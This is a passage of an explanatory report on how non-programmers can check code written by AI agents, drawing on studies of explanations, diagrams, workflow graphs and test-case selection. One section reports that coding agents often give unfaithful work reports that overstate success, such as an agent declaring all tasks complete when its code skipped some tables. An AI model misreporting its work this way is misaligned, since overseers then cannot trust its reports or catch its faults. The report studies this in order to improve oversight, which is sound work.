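The result for formulas is surprising, since only the formula shows how a number was calculated. Perhaps the students rarely looked at the formulas, or looked and couldn't tell which were wrong. The eight errors may also have been noticeable from the numbers alone. And with 113 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Still, it is evidence against assuming that an expert can oversee a script just because she can see it. Galletta and his co-authors warned practitioners to be cautious even about spreadsheets that someone has "audited".

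### Judging by the results

Many people don't try to read the formula. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar et al., 2022) discusses the finding that users judged formulas by eyeballing the results.

There are good reasons to check the results instead of the formulas. If people who can see the formulas find no more errors than people who see only the numbers, then reading formulas is a poor use of their time. Checking results also uses a domain expert's knowledge. A payroll manager will immediately see that a monthly salary of £300,000 is wrong, even if she knows nothing about formulas.

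Checking the output by eye catches only errors that look odd. A salary that is 2 per cent too low looks like any other salary, and a record that the script has skipped, such as an untested patient's, doesn't appear at all. Checking by eye also works least well when there are too many records to go through by hand, which is a common reason for experts to delegate the task.

### Short tasks and real work

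In some ways, these laboratory tasks make readers look better than they would be at work. Participants knew that their task was to read the code or rules. Zi and colleagues told their students to expect bugs, and half of the functions had them, as did half of the trigger-action rules in the 2019 experiment. A pharmacist whose last fifty lists were fine has much less reason to read the next script closely. The participants also weren't hurrying to get back to a queue of patients.

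In other ways, the tasks understate what experts can do. The students in Boston had never seen the functions before, and they could not run the code on an input of their own, ask a colleague or come back to it the next day. Someone who uses the same script every month can do all of this, and may learn the few bits of notation that matter for her work.

Few researchers have followed people for long enough to see whether they later discover faults they first missed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, say theirs is the first empirical study of how users debug trigger-action rules from beginning to end, including how well they fix them. *Expert and Novice End-User Spreadsheet Debugging* similarly notes that little is known about how individuals behave while debugging spreadsheets, although it cites research that found errors in 94 per cent of real-world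 spreadsheets. A single short test can't show whether a person who misses a fault in March will discover it in June, when a patient who should have been on the list turns up at the counter.

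## Experiments with plain-language explanations of code

If the pharmacist can't read the blood-test line, the agent can tell her in English what it does. This helps only if the explanation is accurate and she notices when the method it describes is wrong. Virk and Liu checked every explanation against the code and corrected it by hand where necessary. Their two surveys therefore show only how well people judge a method from an accurate description.

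### Ten marketers and eight analyses

The first survey had ten participants who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, and none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of data from a fictional television company. One task was to explain sudden peaks in sales, and another was to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. For each task, participants read a language model's account of its methods and results but not its code, and listed every shortcoming they could find, including missing steps.

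Virk and Liu did a lot to make participants suspicious of the AI. Each task had a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before judging it, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

Even so, the group did not consistently catch any flaw. Many flaws were found by only one person, and everybody missed some that Virk and Liu class as safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to an unsound decision. In one task, the model looked for the conditions that would maximize sales but considered only values within the company's past range. Nobody objected, although it is not unusual for a company to spend more on advertising than it ever has before.

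The participants could handle some technical material. About 72 per cent of the flaws they identified involved data science and only a third involved marketing (a flaw could count as both). But some of their objections were mistaken. For example, a real estate manager wanted to use more of the data for testing a forecast than for building it, when more should go to building it.

The sample of ten people was small, and no data analysts read the same explanations for comparison. A specialist who had only the text might also have missed some of these flaws.

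### Knowledge that stayed unused

Most of the ten participants did not notice that the model's explanation of the sales peaks ignored the time of year, though they presumably knew that people buy more before holidays. Virk and Liu conclude that people find it hard to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants often judged a method as a whole and overlooked its details. One marketing associate approved of comparing two forecasting models because the comparison seemed productive. Others showed little interest in methods and asked for charts and concrete figures.

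In the task of adding variables that help predict sales, nobody named a variable that the model should have added. Virk and Liu did not test why participants overlooked omissions like this more often than stated errors. One plausible reason is that readers can disagree with a sentence that states a false step, but when a step is missing, every sentence may be acceptable, so they have to think of the step unprompted and then notice that it isn't there.

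An analysis of sales also leaves out an unlimited number of things, so how many omissions people "miss" depends partly on which ones the researchers thought of. Omissions are more clearly defined in the pharmacist's case, because each of the 200 patients is either on the list or not.

### Steps and alternatives

In the second survey, Virk and Liu tried two remedies on 18 new participants. They presented each explanation as a series of separate steps, since readers may have overlooked the model's decisions when they were buried in paragraphs. Half of the explanations also offered two alternatives for each step, such as a different measure of forecasting error, since readers may not have been able to imagine another way of doing the task.

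The clearest result came from the pricing task, where the model had tried only one price, $1,000, instead of the whole range. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed this, compared with four of the nine who saw steps and alternatives. In the first survey, five of the ten had noticed. With groups this small, chance could explain the gap between eight and four (a standard test for such counts gives p = 0.13). This was also the only flaw that was much easier to find with the steps alone. The second survey also used newly generated responses, so layout was not the only difference between the surveys.

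Showing people alternatives had mixed effects. In three tasks, people found more flaws without them, possibly because the alternatives were technical and the flaws were simple. In four others, people found the most flaws with them, though not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that a list of options may encourage critical thinking in general. Some participants recognized a better alternative when they saw one and others didn't, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference.

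Alternatives might work better when they concern the expert's own subject. A marketer has no particular reason to prefer one measure of forecasting error to another, but a pharmacist is trained to choose between "keep only patients with a test on record" and the alternative, "include patients who have never had a test." However, a person or program first has to recognize that this condition is a choice worth showing her.

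### Translating code by fixed rules

A model that explains code freely decides what to mention. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, took that decision away from the model. Their system, an add-in for Microsoft Excel, works like this:

1. The user types a request. For a spreadsheet of astronauts, it might be "calculate average mission length".
2. Codex, a language model for code, writes Python, which the system runs without showing it to the user.
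3. A conventional program splits the Python into operations, works out what type of data each one handles, and supplies a fixed phrase for each.
4. The user sees the phrases as numbered steps. Here they are: create column "Mission Length"; column "Space Flight (hr)" divided by count "STS" from column "Missions".
5. The user can edit the steps and send them back as a new request.

The second phrase in step 4 reveals an error. STS is the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so the code counts only those. Astronauts who never flew on the shuttle get an empty cell, which a user may notice. But Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission. The code would give him an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5, which doesn't look wrong. A user who sees that the system is counting "STS" can work out the problem and tell it to count the commas in the list of missions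 and add one.

Liu and colleagues call the technique grounded abstraction matching. Abstraction matching is the user's problem of finding the wording and level of detail that will get the intended code. The sentence shown to the user is "grounded" because it comes from the code the system ran. Ideally, sending that sentence back would produce the same code. When the researchers tried this with 126 benchmark requests and 191 that participants had typed, the new code gave the same output about 85 per cent of the time.

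They built the system to teach people how to phrase requests, and say that explanation was not their aim. Still, the technique has an advantage as an explanation, because a fixed rule has no access to the code's purpose. A model writing freely can draw on the user's request as well as the code, and may describe what the code was meant to do instead of what it does. For the blood-test line, a rule for `and` would print all three conditions, including the middle one, "last test is not empty", even if it seemed obvious or unimportant.

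However, the rules produce stiff language and handle only part of Python. In the user study, they failed to produce a sentence for 13 of 159 requests. The designers also had to compromise between words that people understand and words that Codex interpreted reliably. For example, they replaced the programmer's term "string" with "text" after checking that Codex could handle the change.

Half of the study's 24 participants used the system described above. The other half used a version that gave general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into steps and specifying the type of result. Everyone completed all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time, number of requests, mental workload or usability ratings. On the third task, people who saw the translated steps made an average of 4.5 requests, compared with 2.4 in the other group.

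The benefits were in how people worked. Participants who saw the translated steps more often recognized that a result was partly right and built on it. In one task, participants had to find how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won, and one saw immediately from the steps that the code was searching the "Host City" column instead of "Winner". Participants also said the steps made them more confident, but because everyone finished every task, we can't tell from the study whether that confidence was justified.

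This experiment also provides little evidence about the pharmacist. Only three of the 24 participants reported little or no programming experience, and the tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so participants could check the results by eye.

### Correcting code through its explanation

In *IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024), the model wrote the explanation under strict instructions about its form. For queries in SQL, a language for searching databases, it restated its code as a question in the style of the user's own. For Python, it wrote a short description of the logic without jargon. The user read the explanation and, if something was wrong, typed a correction in English and received new code with a new explanation.

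The researchers recruited 20 undergraduates. Nearly all had taken an introductory Python class, and 18 had no experience with databases. Ten used IntelliExplain, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the other ten used ordinary GPT-3.5. Each person attempted ten SQL and ten Python questions, all of which GPT-3.5 had initially answered wrongly.

| | IntelliExplain | Ordinary GPT-3.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
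| SQL questions solved | 21.9% | 10.3% | 11.6 percentage points |
| Python questions solved | 51.7% | 26.4% | 25.3 percentage points |

The gains of 11.6% and 25.3% reported in the paper's abstract are percentage points. Success rates roughly doubled, but most SQL questions still ended in failure. The SQL result is also statistically weaker than its reported p-value of 0.043 suggests. That value appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the same data gives about 0.07. The Python result is statistically significant under either test.

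IntelliExplain also showed users what the code returned when it ran, which the comparison group did not see, so the explanations were not the only difference between the groups. In the Python tasks, it also showed users when the code had failed its tests and prompted them to say what was wrong. Seven of the ten users said they looked at the test results first. The users already knew there was an error and had to locate it, whereas the pharmacist has no failed test to alert her.

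The SQL half of the experiment is closer to the domain expert's situation because those users had to decide for themselves whether the code was right. Every initial query was wrong, but they offered a correction only 53 per cent of the time.

The explanations were part of the reason. Yan and colleagues judged that all of them described the code precisely, but that a reader could find the error from only five of the ten SQL explanations and seven of the ten Python ones. They then examined 60 more explanations of faulty code. Only one contradicted its code, but among the rest, only 51.7 per cent of those for SQL and 66.7 per cent of those for Python made the error easy to see. An explanation that is "precise" in their sense may therefore not be faithful, because it can leave things out.

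When an error did appear in the explanation, it could be as small as one word. Asked for code to find "the kth element" of a list, the model wrote code that sorted the list first, and described the result as the kth *smallest* element. A reader can catch that by comparing the explanation with the request. The same comparison would not help the pharmacist, because a natural way to turn the faulty script back into a question is "Which patients on the drug have an overdue blood test?", which matches what she asked for.

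More detail can reveal more faults. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined whether a reader could recognize bugs in two models' code from a description of the code's behavior. This was possible for 156 of 191 bugs in DeepSeek's code and 169 of 203 in Opus's, or a little over 80 per cent. The rest depended on details of Python, such as the meaning of a function's arguments. Vague or incomplete requests were the largest source of the recognizable bugs, causing 44 to 47 per cent of them. The pharmacist's request is also incomplete, because it doesn't mention untested patients.

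These figures show what a reader could find in principle, but Virk and Liu's participants missed most of what was in the accurate descriptions they had.

### How often model-written explanations are wrong

People who use an agent at work don't have researchers to correct its explanations first. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to explain a program in plain English. They then changed one detail so that the program behaved differently, and asked the model to explain the new version. The model failed if a person comparing the two explanations could not identify the change.

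In one example, the researchers changed a function to return the last item in a collection instead of the smallest, and GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. Across 150 altered versions of programs written by people, GPT-4's explanations reflected the change 49.3 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.2's did so 85.3 per cent of the time. On a separate set of artificial programs, GPT-4's score fell with complexity, from 76.5 per cent for single functions to 17.3 per cent for programs that run several processes at once.

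Khatib and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. Sometimes the second explanation was false because it still described the old behavior. At other times both explanations were true, but neither mentioned the part that had changed. Either kind could mislead the pharmacist. To apply the test to her script, someone could give a model the faulty line and the repaired one and ask it to explain each. If both explanations read "lists patients on the drug who are overdue for a blood test", she can't learn about the 12 from them.

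The models may have done better on this test than they would on her script. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 sometimes flagged an alteration as a mistake because it broke a familiar procedure. The blood-test line doesn't break one, so a model is probably less likely to flag it.

Models also add things to their explanations that aren't in the code. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) classified the errors in 300 summaries by three models. Of these errors, 35 per cent were wrong descriptions of what the code does, and 33 per cent were irrelevant or unsupported statements, such as a purpose that nobody could verify from the code. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many summaries were wrong.

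An agent's account of its own work may cover what it tested and whether it finished, as well as the code itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with the agents' records. In 162 of the reports (37 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. An agent can do a job properly and still describe it inaccurately, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the work was faulty.

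Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these claims, 69 per cent overstated the agent's success. In 71 cases, the agent had said its code would do something that it failed to do under some condition. One agent had to make sure every table in a database got the same indexes, which speed up searches. Its code stopped early if a table already had a certain kind of key, so those tables could be left without the indexes. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. The blood-test script has the same kind of fault, but no developer is there to challenge the agent's report.

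A second model could challenge the reports. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 per cent of them. A version that checked for specific patterns the researchers had identified caught 87 per cent, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers both designed this detector and labelled the reports they tested it on, so it may do less well elsewhere. It also only checks reports against the agent's records. If an agent accurately reported that it had listed everyone whose last test was more than 90 days ago, the detector would not flag the report, even if that was the wrong list to make.

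Bad explanations can mislead even readers who know how to program. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true at a given point in a program. Explanations did not help overall, and low-quality ones reduced the odds of a correct judgement by about 42 per cent while making the programmers more confident. A domain expert, such as a pharmacist, who sees only the explanation has even less to check it against.

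### What the pharmacist would need to read

Here are four ways of describing the blood-test script. They are illustrations and do not come from any of the experiments.

| Description | What she can learn about the 12 |
|---|---|
| "This script finds every patient on the drug who is overdue for a blood test, so that you can follow them up." | Nothing, and "every" is false |
| "Select patients where on drug is true, last test is not empty, and last test is over 90 days ago." | The script requires a test date, but she has to work out whom this excludes |
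| "Of the patients who have a test on record, this lists those last tested more than 90 days ago." | The same, in better English |
| "This list leaves out patients who have never had a test. There are 12 of them." | Who is missing, and how many |

The first description is the most pleasant to read but the least useful. It repeats the pharmacist's request in confident language and adds a purpose. The second is roughly what fixed rules would produce. The second and third both include the condition that causes the trouble, but they leave the pharmacist to draw the conclusion herself. The marketing survey results suggest that many people wouldn't draw it.

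The last description states the omission explicitly, so she can disagree with it. An agent could do the same for every condition in a script by stating what happens to the records that fail it. Nobody has tested whether this would help people like her, and for a script with thirty conditions it would produce a lot of text, most of it unremarkable.

The number 12 depends on the hospital's records, so the agent can't get it from the code alone. It has to run the script and count the patients each condition excludes. It could then report that 38 patients are on the list, 150 are up to date and 12 have no test on record. If it left out the 12, the other two figures would add up to 188, and a pharmacist who knows that 200 patients take the drug could ask about the rest without reading any code.

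## Experiments with diagrams, blocks and workflow graphs

An agent could also draw the blood-test script as a diagram instead of describing it in words. The script drops the 12 untested patients at a point where it treats some patients differently from others, and diagrams are good at showing where a process splits. Researchers have long disagreed about whether people read programs better as diagrams than as text, and much of the early evidence favours text.

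### Circuits and nested boxes

In visual programming, people build a program by connecting boxes or icons instead of typing it. A 1997 review by Whitley, *Visual Programming Languages and the Empirical Evidence For and Against*, found a shortage of evidence, although supporters of visual programming had made large claims for it. *Evaluation Issues for Visual Programming Languages* quotes a 1994 description of pictures as "abstract, instantly comprehensible, and universal". *Metacognitive Theories of Visual Programming* calls the belief that visual programming is better in every respect "superlativism".

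Green, Petre and Bellamy had tested the claims in 1991 with LabVIEW, a commercial language whose programs look like circuit diagrams. Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames (1997) describe that experiment, and their own repetition of it, in *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements*. Five programmers who knew LabVIEW answered 16 questions about small sets of rules. One sample set gave rules for cooking, such as grilling anything leafy and green and roasting anything leafy and hairy but not green. For some questions the programmers had to work out the result from the conditions, and for others the conditions from the result. Each set was shown in one of two kinds of text, as a circuit with symbols for "and", "or" and "not", or as a series of nested boxes. The programmers made few errors, but they answered faster from text than from the diagrams (p = 0.002).

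*When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (Green and Petre, 1992) added a group of electronics designers, who read circuit diagrams for a living. In one task, they saw two programs side by side and judged whether they were the same. Arab (2017), in course slides with the same title, reports that people were fastest when both programs were text and slowest when both were graphical. Arab attributes the difficulty to "knots" in the graphics that the text didn't have.

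Kiper and his co-authors repeated the 1991 experiment with nine programmers who had hardly used LabVIEW. Response times averaged 57 and 67 seconds for the two kinds of text, 107 seconds for the nested boxes and 193 seconds for the circuits. They excluded a tenth programmer who struggled, particularly with the graphics, so the real gap between text and graphics may be larger.

They also tested "technical non-programmers", their term for engineers, engineers' support staff and technical managers. This group was faster with text too, but using graphics slowed them down proportionally less than it slowed the programmers (p = 0.04). Some of text's advantage may therefore come from programmers' years of practice with it. But the technical non-programmers might have taken an introductory programming class, and the category excludes anyone whose work doesn't involve technology.

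Programmers had complained that the lines in the circuits were hard to follow where they crossed, so a new version let them click on a result to light up the wires leading to it. A second group of nine programmers averaged 92 seconds with this version, or 104 after adjusting for their being faster in general. That is roughly half the original time, though still slower than text. The pharmacist would find this feature useful, because "why isn't this patient on the list?" is a backward question.

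Flowcharts have done better than LabVIEW's diagrams. Kiper and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Scanlan in which flowcharts helped people understand complicated procedures, and five earlier experiments by Shneiderman and others in which flowcharts made no significant difference. *Why looking isn't always seeing*, an article on graphical programming, concludes that the choice between text and graphics matters less than whether a notation follows the conventions its expert readers expect, but a pharmacist has no such expectations about program diagrams.

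Reading speed is also a poor measure of oversight, because the pharmacist can spend ten minutes on a diagram if she needs to. Her difficulty is that nobody asks her about untested patients, whereas the participants in these experiments always had a question to answer.

### Process diagrams for people without training

Businesses use diagrams of their work as well as of their software. In *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012) compared BPMN, a standard flowchart notation, with written use cases. In BPMN, rounded boxes stand for activities, diamonds stand for decisions, and horizontal lanes show who does what. A written use case is a numbered list of steps followed by exceptions, such as what happens if the project team finds errors in a document.

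The 196 participants were students. The 155 in the Netherlands and Germany had learned to read process diagrams. The other 41, in Sydney, came from many subjects and had no such training. Everyone first read a text and answered six multiple-choice questions whose answers were not in it, which measured guessing and prior knowledge. They then read about the same processes in one notation, answered the same questions, read the other notation and answered them again.

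These are the average scores out of six for the Sydney students:

| Order | Before | After first notation | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then diagrams (22 students) | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |
| Diagrams, then text (19 students) | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |

Text alone significantly improved their scores, but diagrams alone did not. Among the trained students, each significantly improved scores. When Ottensooser and colleagues compared the two gains directly, the difference in the Sydney group could easily have been chance (p = 0.24), so the experiment doesn't establish that untrained people understand text better than diagrams.

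Oddly, text raised scores by 0.8 when it came first but by almost nothing when it came after the diagrams. If untrained readers found text easier, it should have helped in either position. Perhaps the students who had struggled through eight pages of diagrams had lost patience, or perhaps the groups were too small to give a reliable result. The advice to put the text first and the diagram second still suits both groups of readers, and an agent could follow it without extra work.

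Even the best result in Sydney was only 3.55 out of six, on questions that asked for facts stated in the material. Ritchi, Jans and colleagues (2018) later found, in *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types*, that the best format depended on the task.

### A graph of a finished run

The experiment closest to the pharmacist's situation is recent. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built a tool called Trace2Flow, which turns the record of an agent's finished run into a graph. Each box, or node, is a step such as reading a file, and each connecting line shows data passing from one step to another. The tool works in three stages:

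1. It matches the agent's tool calls to known types of step.
2. A language model reads the user's request, the record of the run and the step types, and works out how the steps fit together.
3. A compiler turns the model's answer into a graph and checks that the connections make sense.

The user can click on a step to see what went into it and what came out, change its settings and run it again.

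The 20 participants all used AI agents at least weekly, but 13 had not built or edited an automated workflow in the past month. In each session, a participant read a workplace scenario and the prompt given to the agent, watched a replay of the run, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. All 46 sessions provided an ordinary chat window with a progress checklist and the final output, and in half of them the participant could also open the graph.

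With the graph, they judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions (65 per cent), compared with 7 of 23 (30 per cent) without it. The difference is statistically significant, but it varied a good deal between the four tasks:

| Task | What went wrong | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles | The prompt mixed up where relevant and irrelevant articles should go | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
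| Catalogue books | The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Add new customer reviews | The agent read the old reviews but didn't use them to filter out repeats | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Screen job applicants | The agent accepted a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

In the first two tasks, the error changed the shape of the graph. The articles went down the wrong branches, and the books had two branches where there should have been three. One participant noticed the missing branch just by counting.

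In the review task, the graph also contained evidence of the mistake, because no line ran from the old reviews to the step that should have used them. Four of the six people who could open the graph still missed this. A missing line between two existing boxes is evidently harder to notice than a missing branch. In the job applicant task, the graph could add little because the agent had misread a CV. One participant had accepted that run because the results had three rows for three CVs.

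### Checking one thing against another

Wu and colleagues also watched how people reached their judgements. When participants looked only at the final output, they were right in 1 session out of 10. When they looked only at the graph, they were right in neither of 2 sessions, though that is too few to say much. When they looked at the output and the graph separately, they were right in 4 sessions out of 8.

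Participants who compared sources were the most successful, for example those who checked the output against the prompt or reran a step and compared its result with the final one. They were right in 17 of 23 sessions, including 11 of 13 with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Comparing sources therefore seems to help even with an ordinary chat window. However, participants chose how to check, and someone who already suspects an error has more reason to start comparing.

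The pharmacist's careful check of her 38 names is an output check. She would benefit from comparing the number of patients on the drug with the number who reach each later stage.

Every run that participants judged contained an error, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored 100 per cent. Without error-free runs, the study can't show whether the graph made people better at telling good runs from bad or just more suspicious. There is some evidence that it helped them understand the process, since people with the graph answered 82 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with 57 per cent without the graph.

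People with the Trace2Flow graph also had more information, including the inputs and outputs of every step. A plain numbered list with the same details might have worked as well. Ottensooser and colleagues put the same facts into their texts and diagrams, and found neither format clearly better. The benefit of Trace2Flow may therefore come mostly from the intermediate results it shows, and less from the graph format.

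Like a model's written explanation, the graph could show what the user asked for instead of what the agent did. The compiler's checks might not catch this, because a graph can be consistent and still misrepresent the run. Wu and colleagues refined and checked the tool on the tasks they used in the study, so their participants faced less of this risk than ordinary users would.

### Changing the process

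After each judgement, participants had to adapt the process to a related task, such as screening the same applicants for a different job. They either edited the graph or wrote a new prompt with the old one available. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with the prompt, but the difference was not significant. Both methods took about the same time.

Six of the seven people who had recently built workflows preferred to edit the graph, compared with only three of the other 13. Five of those 13 complained about how much they would have to learn, and one hesitated to delete or change steps because he or she didn't know what each one did.

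Editing a visual program can be slow even for people who know how. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a site about software research, summarizes a later paper by Green and Petre in which adding new code to an existing LabVIEW program took 508 seconds. A domain expert may need a diagram to notice an error, but she can then avoid editing the diagram herself by describing the error to the agent in words.

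### Helper columns and blocks

Spreadsheets can also show intermediate steps, and many domain experts already know how to read them. *ColDeco* (2023) presents a tool for checking code that a language model has written to fill a new column in a table. The tool splits the calculation into helper columns, one for each intermediate step. It also groups the rows and shows a few examples of different cases. In describing the tool, Microsoft says one reason for such checks is that AI can misread the user's intent or overlook important data.

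In the tool's user study, 24 people checked whether programs written by a language model were correct. Virk and Liu cite research as evidence that faults are easier to diagnose with helper columns, summary columns and editors in which people connect nodes. They think forms other than prose may help people judge more reliably, which fits their own finding that marketers overlooked flaws in written explanations.

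The blood-test script produces a list that leaves out some patients, but a helper column has a cell for every row in the table. This advantage has little to do with how the column looks. The 12 patients would still be there, with "no" under both "has a test on record" and "overdue". Grouping would help even more, because the 200 rows fall into three kinds and the pharmacist could look at one example of each, including a patient who has never had a test.

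In a block editor, people assemble a program from labelled pieces that fit together only in permitted ways. This removes the unfamiliar symbols that troubled many of the students in Boston, but it doesn't change the logic. If the pharmacist saw three blocks joined by "and", she would still have to work out which patients fail the second condition.

### Drawing the blood-test script

The obvious flowchart of the blood-test line would not help her much either. The line contains one `if`, so the chart would have one diamond containing all three conditions, with a "yes" arrow to the list and a "no" arrow to the next patient. The chart would be accurate, but the 12 untested patients would follow the same "no" arrow as the 150 who are up to date. Even if the chart printed the number of patients beside each arrow, she would see 38 and 162, and 162 would look like a reasonable number of patients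 who don't need a test.

To make the 12 visible, the diagram has to separate the conditions and show where patients go when they fail each one. All 200 patients are on the drug, so the first condition removes nobody. The rest could look like this:

```
200 patients on the drug
 |
 Is there a test on record?
 |-- no:   12   NOT ON THE LIST
 |-- yes: 188
      |
      Was the last test over 90 days ago?
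      |-- no:  150   NOT ON THE LIST
      |-- yes:  38   ON THE LIST
```

The 12 now have their own branch, with a number and a label. It would be even better if she could click on the number to see their names, since she may recognize some of them. A script with thirty conditions would need a much larger diagram, which might soon have the tangled lines that slowed down readers of LabVIEW. The agent could hide the less important branches, but somebody would have to decide which ones those are, and a coder might well include "no test on record".

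Trace2Flow would probably not produce this diagram. It builds its graph from the agent's tool calls, and running a script is a single call, so the blood-test script might appear as one box with 200 patients going in and 38 coming out. Steps in ordinary workflows can also contain code. Wu and colleagues analysed 10,803 public templates from n8n, a platform for automating office tasks, and found that 54 per cent had at least one step written in custom code. A pharmacist who opened such a step would again face code she can't read. To draw the three groups, a program would have to analyse the script itself, as Liu and colleagues' fixed rules do when they turn code into sentences.

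### From frequent agent users to a pharmacist

Wu and colleagues based the Trace2Flow tasks on n8n templates of typical length, so graph size is not the main obstacle to applying the results more widely. The typical n8n template has 17 steps, and its longest route from start to finish has eight. The templates used in the study had longest routes of five to ten steps, although some were simplified for the tasks. But a quarter of n8n templates have 25 steps or more, and the study provides no evidence about those. The tasks also involved little data, such as three CVs or 20 books, so participants could have checked every item by hand.

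The participants are a bigger problem. They were between 18 and 32 years old, and many of the places where Wu and colleagues recruited them were online communities for people who build or automate things with AI. Those with no recent experience of workflow tools may still have been able to program. The results for the untrained students in Sydney suggest that people who have never seen such diagrams may get less from them, but those students worked from printed pages and could not click on a step to see the data.

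The participants also had a description of what each task was supposed to achieve, so the person who noticed the missing branch for non-fiction books knew that there should be a third sheet. Nobody has told the pharmacist that untested patients belong on the list. She has to work that out from her own training when she sees a branch with 12 patients on it. She is better placed to do so than anyone in the study, but the study didn't test that ability.

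## Experiments with test cases and guided walkthroughs

Even if a diagram gives the 12 untested patients their own branch, the pharmacist still has to notice that the branch ends in the wrong place. A test case, which pairs one concrete input with the result the script should give for it, can be presented to her as a question: should a patient who takes the drug and has never had a blood test be on the list?

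Any pharmacist could readily say how the code should handle a particular patient. The harder part is thinking of a patient the tests missed, because anyone who does has already found the fault. Programmers usually invent their own test cases, but a domain expert may need a system to find them.

### Choosing between programs without reading them

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built such a system and called it APEL. They wanted material for training language models, namely questions in English paired with SQL programs that answer them correctly. Their idea was that people who can't read SQL could still pick out the correct program by judging what it returns. APEL works like this:

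1. The language model Codex writes thousands of programs for one question. APEL discards those that won't run, groups those that behave alike and keeps the 16 most common groups as candidates. The more often Codex produced a candidate, the higher its starting probability.
2. APEL searches for a small database on which the likely candidates return different results.
3. The person sees the question, the database and up to six results in random order, and picks the right result or "none of the above".
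4. APEL raises the probability of the candidates that return the chosen result and lowers the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with another database, but stops after three questions or once a candidate's probability exceeds 90 per cent.

For one question, the program had to return the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty candidate program returned every first name that appeared among both the cat owners and the dog owners. This error is hard to spot in the code, even for an expert, but easy to spot with a database where Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat, because the program returns "Alice" although neither student has both.

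APEL finds such a database by generating many large ones at random and keeping the one that best separates the candidates. It then deletes records, a few at a time, while trying to keep the database just as informative. The result can have at most 30 records, so that a person can work out the answer by looking at them.

### The calculation for the blood-test script

APEL doesn't eliminate a candidate after one answer, since people make mistakes. It uses Bayes' rule, which for a candidate program s, an input i and an answer r gives:

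```
p(s | r) = p(s) × p(r | s(i)) / Σ p(s′) × p(r | s′(i))
```

Here p(s) is the candidate's probability before the person answers, and s(i) is the result the candidate returns for the input i. p(r | s(i)) is the chance that the person would answer r if s(i) were the right result. The sum runs over all candidates so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the blood-test script has two possible versions. The version that skips untested patients has a probability of 0.7, and the version that flags them has 0.3. The pharmacist answers correctly 90 per cent of the time. The system shows her an untested patient, and she says "flag".

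She had a 0.9 chance of saying this if the second version is right, and a 0.1 chance of saying it by mistake if the first is right. Multiplying these by the versions' prior probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability of the second version rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. If she says "flag" for another untested patient, it rises to about 0.97 and the questions stop. The second update assumes that her mistakes are independent, but somebody who misunderstood the first question would probably misunderstand the next one too.

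APEL chooses inputs by their expected information gain, which is the amount by which an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the right program:

```
H(p)  = − Σ p(s) × log2 p(s)
IG(i) = H(p) − expected value of H(p) after the answer
```

H is the entropy of the probabilities, measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, H is 0.881 bits. Before asking about the untested patient, the system assigns a probability of 0.34 to the answer "flag", which would leave 0.734 bits, and 0.66 to "don't flag", which would leave 0.267 bits. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.425 bits, so the expected gain is 0.881 − 0.425, or about 0.46 bits.

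| Patient shown | Version that skips the untested | Version that flags them | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested 30 days ago | not on the list | not on the list | 0 |
| Tested 120 days ago | on the list | on the list | 0 |
| Never tested | not on the list | on the list | 0.46 bits |

The pharmacist learns nothing about which version she has from a patient tested 120 days ago, because both versions flag that patient. The same is true of all 38 patients on her list. Looking up the 150 who are up to date wouldn't help either.

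### Eleven students and 240 questions

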